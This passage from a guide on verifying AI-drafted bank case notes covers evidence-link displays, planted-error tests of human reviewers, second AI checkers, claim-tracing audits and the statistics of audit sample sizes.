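The main argument for showing the source passage next to the claim is that it saves time. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested this layout with 46 clinicians and medical students. Clicking a sentence in a patient summary opened the original note beside it, scrolled to the matching sentence and highlighted it. Participants rated the design's usability 86 out of 100 and liked being able to check only the statements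 that mattered to them. The study did not measure whether they caught errors.

But a short passage can leave out context. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people judging lists and summaries tended to be more accurate with the full article than with passages, although the difference was not statistically significant. The Alder form should open at the cash line, with the rest easy to scroll through. An identity link always needs both records side by side.

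Software could also mark each claim with the result of its automatic check. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes an interface that labels claims as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and gives a sentence a green background if the sources fully support it. A reviewer who saw 37 of the 40 claims in a case note marked green would think the work was nearly done. Marking only the other three would direct the reviewer's attention to what still needs checking.

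Marking only the claims that fail the check has two drawbacks. First, readers can't tell whether an unmarked claim passed or the check failed to run, which is why Proof-Carrying Numbers marks the numbers that pass. Second, people may respond to a warning by dismissing the text instead of investigating it. When Li and Aral highlighted uncertain passages, participants trusted the answers less, but they also clicked less and spent less time evaluating them.

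A bank can deal with both by stating at the top of the note how many claims the software checked, and by giving a specific reason for each warning, such as "The cited line is a credit limit", so that the reviewer knows what to resolve. An orange background alone doesn't provide that. The display should also avoid the word "verified". Parambath and colleagues' software classed a sentence as verified if its wording was similar enough to a sentence in the source, and a sentence about the wrong Daniel Okafor could easily pass that test.

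### Ordering claims by risk

If reviewers are going to check only some of the links, the bank can list the claims in order of potential harm, using scores like VetScore's. A reviewer who opens 15 links would then cover the claims most likely to change the decision.

Reviewers may never open the links at the bottom of the list, and if a model ranks the claims, it may put an important one there. One solution is for the reviewer to open the links for the 12 highest-ranked claims and for three that software chooses at random from the other 28. Each lower-ranked claim then has about an 11% chance of being checked, and 100 notes produce 300 such checks, enough to show whether the ranking regularly puts serious errors too low. The note should stay in its normal order, with the ranking in a separate list, so that the reviewer can follow the argument.

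### Claims the reviewer must open

The bank can also block approval until the reviewer has opened every identity link and total. A quick look at the cited record is most misleading for these claims, and a typical note has only a few of them. But a compulsory click can become a habit, and some reviewers will conclude that everything optional is safe to skip.

Asking reviewers for a decision works better than asking them for a click. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a summary of research on over-reliance on machines, reports that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. The software could show the two Okafor records without the agent's verdict and ask the reviewer to choose "same", "different" or "unresolved". This takes longer, so the bank should limit it to claims that could change the outcome.

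For totals, the reviewer could choose between definitions of what the total includes. An experiment in *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018) gives some support for this. People checked numerical claims in articles either by writing database queries or by using a tool that suggested queries to choose from. With the tool, they were about six times faster and found all of the wrong claims, compared with 30% without it. A reviewer of the Alder note could see the total with and without the reversed deposit, each defined in plain words, and choose the one that fits the rule.

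Correcting a claim should be as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If a bank reviewer has to rewrite a sentence, find new evidence and fill in a form to reject a claim, some errors will stay in the note because accepting them takes one click. A single button that sends the claim back to the agent with a short comment would remove most of that effort.

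### Testing attention with planted errors

A bank can test its reviewers by inserting known errors into some notes and counting how many they catch. This also gives reviewers a reason to keep looking when real errors are rare. People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Reviewers' beliefs about the agent's error rate can greatly affect how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI models as reviewers. When the models were told that the error rate was 3% but it was really 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review. In the experiment's units, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but errors that reached the client counted as a loss of 135 minutes per draft. Human reviewers may react less strongly,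 but a bank should still be careful about repeating a supplier's accuracy figure to its staff. Results from planted errors would give staff a more realistic idea of what they miss.

There are several objections:

- A planted error could end up in a real case record. It is safer to put altered copies of closed cases in the queue, although reviewers then spend time on cases that need no decision.
- Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as *Counting the Bandages* warns, so the results can make reviewers look better than they are. A bank should copy errors that its agent has really made, such as a namesake's court record or a total that includes a reversed deposit.
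- Staff may see the tests as a trap. It helps to tell them in advance that tests happen and to use the results to improve workloads and training before using them to judge individuals.
- One person sees few tests. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

### Recording which links were opened

If an error turns up later, the bank can use a log of opened links to see whether the reviewer looked at the evidence and missed the error or never looked. It can fix the first with a clearer display, and the second by giving reviewers more time or requiring a check. Across many cases, the log also shows which kinds of claims reviewers habitually skip.

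But a reviewer can open a link without checking the claim. In *PaperTrail*, participants using the more detailed interface clicked 12.5 times on average, compared with 8.3 for the less detailed one. The difference was not statistically significant, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues point out that extra clicks can come from confusion as well as careful checking. If managers set a target for opened links, reviewers will probably open more links and read less of each. The log is more useful for finding claims whose links were never opened than for proving that reviewers checked the others.

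### Whether a second AI checker helps

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the participants who caught the fewest errors had been told that "a different AI" would check each answer. The researchers had actually instructed that model to justify the answers, although it sometimes flagged wrong ones anyway. A model instructed to find faults would presumably do better. Still, the result shows how readily people accept an error when a second system seems to confirm it.

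*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found the same weakness in an earlier experiment. People judging factual claims were most accurate when ChatGPT gave a correct explanation. When its explanation was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% when they saw retrieved passages instead.

A checker can also do harm when it gives no warning. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes two errors people make with automated help: following wrong advice and overlooking problems the system did not flag. A reviewer who sees no warning about Daniel Okafor may assume the identity link is confirmed.

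A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose 100 claims are wrong. The checker catches 85% of the errors in one group of 70, and 10% of the other 30, which are misattributions or wrongly defined totals. A reviewer working alone catches 40% of both kinds. Assume the reviewer also fixes everything the checker correctly flags.

| Who checks | Ordinary errors missed | Misattributions and wrong definitions missed | Total missed |
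| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer alone | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Checker, with a reviewer who looks only at flags | 10.5 | 27 | 37.5 |
| Checker, with a reviewer who still checks identities and totals | 10.5 | 16.2 | 26.7 |

The checker reduces the total number of errors even if the reviewer stops looking beyond what it flags. But errors that can name an innocent person or reverse the decision become more common unless the reviewer keeps checking for them. False alarms also make the flags less useful.

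A second checker may be most useful for finding omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that in legal drafting, the only way to find what an AI tool missed is to redo its work. A reviewer rarely has time for that, but a second model can do it. Fox and colleagues had a model list the important facts in a medical consultation without seeing the note, and then checked whether the note contained each one. Flagging notes that lacked a critical fact caught only 21% of the notes with an omission, but it wrongly flagged just one of 47 complete notes. The flag also named the missing fact, so a person could check it quickly.

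For the Alder case, the second model should therefore work from the case file alone. The reviewer should see the problems it flags along with the relevant passages, but no approval marks or explanations of why a claim is right. If the model finds Okafor's email about the clearance sale, the warning can be as short as "The note does not mention this email", with the email open beside it.

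## Measuring how many wrong statements get through

Automatic checks and careful reviewers should reduce the number of false statements in finished notes, but the bank needs two further tests to find out how many are left. In a claim-tracing audit, people check a sample of real notes against the original systems. In a seeded-error test, the bank plants known errors and records which step catches each one. The audit measures how often notes are wrong in practice, and the seeded test can also cover errors too rare to turn up in a sample.

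### Tracing claims without the agent's links

An auditor could work through the sample like this:

1. Write down what counts as an error, which errors are serious and what rate is acceptable, before seeing any results.
2. Draw notes at random from everything the bank finished in the period, including alerts it closed.
3. Split each note into claims by hand, or correct the software's split. Any claim the software missed never had a check, so it belongs in the audit.
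4. Hide the agent's links. For each claim, go to the ledger, register or customer file and work out the answer from there.
5. Have a second person trace the same claims independently, and a third settle disagreements.
6. Only then open the links, and record whether each cited item exists and supports its claim.

Hiding the links from the auditor matters most for claims whose cited record is genuine, such as the director's disqualification. An auditor who starts from the customer file instead of the link has the director's passport and can search the register with his full date of birth. An auditor who pulls Alder's March entries from the ledger will also see the reversed deposit that the agent's query filtered out.

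If a source has changed since the agent read it, the auditor should use the stored copy to decide whether the claim was right at the time.

Some claims can't be settled from the records and need their own category. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, looked in earlier hospital notes for support for each fact in physicians' own discharge summaries and found it for only 18.8%. The other facts may still be correct, since the physicians also knew things from talking to patients and colleagues. A bank reviewer may similarly have added something from a phone call, so the auditor has to ask the reviewer.

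Support judges raise false alarms, so their flags also can't be treated as a count of errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) re-examined 606 claims that an automatic checker had rejected. Only 284 contradicted the guidelines, and 235 were consistent with them. Another 50 were correct according to an outside source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. Because the same mistakes recurred across runs, the 284 errors included only 59 distinct ones. An audit should report both the total number of errors and the number of distinct errors.

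The second auditor is worth the cost. In the hospital study by Chung and colleagues, clinicians usually agreed about the claims in AI-written summaries, but agreement was only 34% on claims that at least one of the three had marked "not supported". Part of that drop is arithmetic, because when one clinician dissents from the other two, only one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%. Still, a figure so close to 33% suggests that many of these verdicts came from one clinician whom the other two contradicted, so a single auditor's list of errors could be badly wrong.

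Tracing a note's claims to their sources can't reveal what the note leaves out. For perhaps one in ten of the sampled notes, an experienced investigator should work the case from the start without reading the note, and then compare their findings with it.

### Why one accuracy figure hides serious errors

Suppose an audit traces all 2,000 claims in 50 notes, with these invented results:

| Type of claim | Claims | Wrong | Error rate |
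| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record facts and document passages | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% |
| Computed claims | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Null-result claims | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Identity links | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Judgements | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| All claims | 2,000 | 22 | 1.1% |

The bank could truthfully report that 98.9% of claims were right, even though 4 of the 50 identity links checked (8%) named the wrong person or company. It could raise the overall figure by having the agent write more easy sentences about dates and addresses. Because the sample is small, the true error rate for identity links could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

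Errors of the same type also differ in the harm they do. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes of medical consultations. They found 191 sentences (1.47%) containing something the consultation didn't support. Of these, 84 could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is nearly one for every five notes. The doctors also found 286 equally serious omissions, which an accuracy figure for the written sentences would not count.

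A bank can judge how serious an error is by asking whether it could have changed the decision or led to an innocent person being accused. *CARE* (2026), a method for checking medical summaries, grades how well the evidence supports a claim separately from how important the claim is. Separate grades would let a bank distinguish a slightly wrong cash total, which may be decisive, from a completely wrong office address, which may matter little.

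### Planting errors to test each layer

The altered copies of closed cases that test reviewers' attention can test the software as well. For Alder, the tester could make these changes:

- **False total.** Change £118,400 to £114,800 in the text. A harder version also replaces the stored query with one that counts by booking date, so that the wrong figure recomputes.
- **Swapped namesake.** Replace the register entry with one for another Daniel Okafor born in the same month, and state the match as fact.
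- **Altered quotation.** In a quotation from Okafor's email about the clearance sale, change "March" to "May".
- **Removed record.** Delete every mention of the £45,000 payment from the note. In another copy, delete the payment from the case file as well, so that only a fresh search of the bank's systems can find it.

Planting an error in a finished note tests the checks and the reviewer. To test the agent as well, the tester can plant the error before the agent starts, for example by adding a record for a different person with the same name to the search results.

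*CuraView* (2026) plants errors in individual sentences of hospital summaries, using only the section on the hospital stay because it corresponds directly to the patient's records. A bank should likewise plant errors only in statements that a record can prove right or wrong. Someone other than the tester should then confirm that each planted error is wrong, since a faulty test set can make a weak system look safe, as it did in Huyut's sanctions test.

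The bank can record the results in a table like this:

| Planted error | Number planted | Caught by fixed checks | Caught by support judge | Caught by reviewer | Reached the final note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False total, text only | 60 | | | | |
| False total, query changed too | 60 | | | | |
| Swapped namesake | 60 | | | | |
| Altered quotation | 60 | | | | |
| Record removed from the note | 60 | | | | |
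| Record removed from the case file | 60 | | | | |
| None (unaltered notes) | 60 | | | | |

Each error goes in the column for the step that caught it first, so the last four columns add up to 60. In the bottom row, every catch is a false alarm. The bank should also run the support judge on errors that the fixed checks already caught. Otherwise it won't know whether the judge would catch them if one of those checks failed.

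An overall catch rate across the rows would be meaningless, because it would depend on how many errors of each type the tester chose to plant. The bank can instead multiply the share of planted errors that get through in each row by the agent's own rate for that type of error. If an audit of first drafts finds that 3% of identity links are wrong, and half of the swapped namesakes reach the final note, about 1.5% of the identity links in finished notes should be wrong. If the audit of finished notes finds 8%, as in the example above, the planted namesakes were probably easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes.

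Finding which part of the system makes mistakes requires a different test from planting errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples about 200 sentences from each agent's output in a multi-agent system and reports a separate error rate for each agent. A bank could do this with the agents that search, summarise and draft, to learn whether a wrong date of birth came from the search or the drafting.

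### How many claims to check

Suppose an audit finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p and the claims are independent, the chance of finding n correct claims and nothing else is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It works for samples of more than about 30. The next table gives the upper bound when the audit finds a few errors.

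| Errors found | 100 claims | 300 claims | 1,000 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

Finding no errors in a sample of 100 claims is weak evidence that few claims are wrong. If 1% of claims were wrong, there would still be a 37% chance of finding no errors in 100 claims, but only a 5% chance in 300.

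*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, adds that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly people looked. If auditors notice only 80% of errors and find none in a sample of 300, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.25% instead of 1%. The bank can estimate the share that auditors notice by planting errors in the audit sample.

The bounds apply separately to each type of claim. A sample of 300 mixed claims with no errors might include only eight identity links, too few to show almost anything about the rate of misattribution. The bank may need a few hundred notes to collect 300 identity links, but the auditors can skip most of the other claims in them. At the clinicians' pace of nearly two and a half minutes per judgement, two people each judging all 300 claims would need about 24 hours in total, and identity links will take longer.

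Claims from one note are not independent. If the agent picks the wrong Daniel Okafor, every sentence about his past may be wrong, and if it picks the right one, they may all be right. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per note and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same note. With a correlation of 0.1, a clean sample of 300 claims gives these results:

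| Sample | Equivalent independent claims | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 claims from each of 10 notes | 77 | 3.9% |
| 3 claims from each of 100 notes | 250 | 1.2% |
| 1 claim from each of 300 notes | 300 | 1.0% |

The bank should sample a few claims from each of many notes. It should also spread the notes across alert types and months, since one bad query template can put the same error in hundreds of notes.

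### Three audits from medicine and law

The hospital study by Chung and colleagues is the closest model for tracing claims. Clinicians received each patient's records as a PDF without links and searched for the evidence themselves. Three clinicians judged every claim, and the majority decided the verdict. If all three disagreed, two more judged the claim, and another helped settle any remaining dispute.

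The study used these verdicts to test VeriFact, an automatic checker. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. VeriFact matched the clinicians' final verdict on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims in the AI-written summaries. Chung and colleagues suggest that it outperforms the average clinician, whose agreement with colleagues peaked at 88.5%. But that peak was for single claims, where VeriFact scored only 0.3 points higher. The comparison also favours VeriFact, because it was measured against a majority verdict, which contains fewer slips than the individual opinions used to measure clinicians. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a later test on 30 patients, handles this better by comparing each of seven physicians with the majority of the other six. A bank that compares its support judge with staff should do the same.

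Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues published the final version of the data, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, in August 2026. It has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from newer open models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. A bank could use it to try out a judge before building its own test set.

SourceCheckup, a system from Stanford, tests whether medical answers are supported by the sources they cite. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the system generates questions from medical websites and a Reddit forum, splits each answer into statements and has GPT-4 compare them with the sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. In one failure, a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator but cited a source that discussed only another type.

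Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 questions in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. This suggests that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers, because if they occurred independently, 76% of answers with four statements would contain at least one. Banks should report both the share of statements that are unsupported and the share of notes that contain one, because a reviewer approves whole notes.

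SourceCheckup accepts a statement if any source in the same answer supports it, so a statement can pass even when the source cited for it doesn't support it. A bank's audit should test each link against the claim it is attached to.

Newer models still have this problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked, but only 39% to 77% of the cited statements passed a fact-check. The method is strict because it counts uncertain cases as failures and applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Accuracy also fell as the agents did more research, which is more worrying for banks. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, accuracy dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80%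 to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. An audit should therefore include plenty of long investigations.

Other tests of research agents give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. A bank can use the same test methods, but it can't assume its own system will have the same error rates.

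The Stanford study of legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), is the most useful model for testing commercial products. The researchers wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they couldn't pick questions to suit the results. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4 between March and May 2024, and graded the answers by hand. A fourth person, who had seen only the written instructions, re-graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

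Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning correct but citing a source that didn't support it. By that definition, the three legal tools they tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim Magesh and colleagues accept only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A bank's audit needs a separate count of misgrounded claims, which are true but have the wrong link. Such a claim does no harm to the decision in that case, but it shows that the agent's links can't be trusted.

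An audit should also count missing answers, because an agent that writes very little can have a low error rate. In the same study, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI had one of the lowest hallucination rates, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and accurate answers to only about a fifth.

Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to its other tool three times and granted it only after they published their first results. A bank should put the right to run such tests in its contract with a supplier.

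### When to test again

Test results apply to one version of a system. LexisNexis released a new generation of its tool after Magesh and colleagues had finished testing, and they make no claims about it. At a bank, at least four kinds of change should trigger a retest:

- **A new model**, whether it writes the notes or judges them. The contract should require the supplier to announce model changes.
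- **Changed prompts or steps.** Asgari and colleagues had their model extract facts from each consultation before writing the note, which sounds like the more careful method. Serious unsupported statements rose from 4 to 25 across 25 notes, and serious omissions rose from 24 to 47.
- **A new data source.** A second company register brings new namesakes and may leave fields empty that the old one filled in.
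- **A changed table definition.** Suppose the bank starts to record reversals as negative cash deposits. The query for Alder's deposits now returns £108,800, with the £9,600 already taken off. If the agent still subtracts the reversal, it gets £99,200, and no error message appears.

Detecting such changes by comparing a new random sample with the old one takes a lot of checking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, the bank would need about 2,300 independent claims from before the change and as many from after it. The bank would have less to check if it kept a set of perhaps 100 closed cases with agreed answers, ran them again after every change and compared the notes claim by claim. Small differences can still be due to chance. In another of Asgari and colleagues' comparisons, a new prompt reduced serious unsupported statements from 4 to 1, but these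 numbers are too small to prove an improvement.

Developers will gradually adjust the prompts until those 100 cases pass, so the bank should regularly replace some of the cases and keep others hidden from the developers. It should also repeat the full audit on recent notes at least once a year, because the mix of customers and alerts can change even when the software doesn't.
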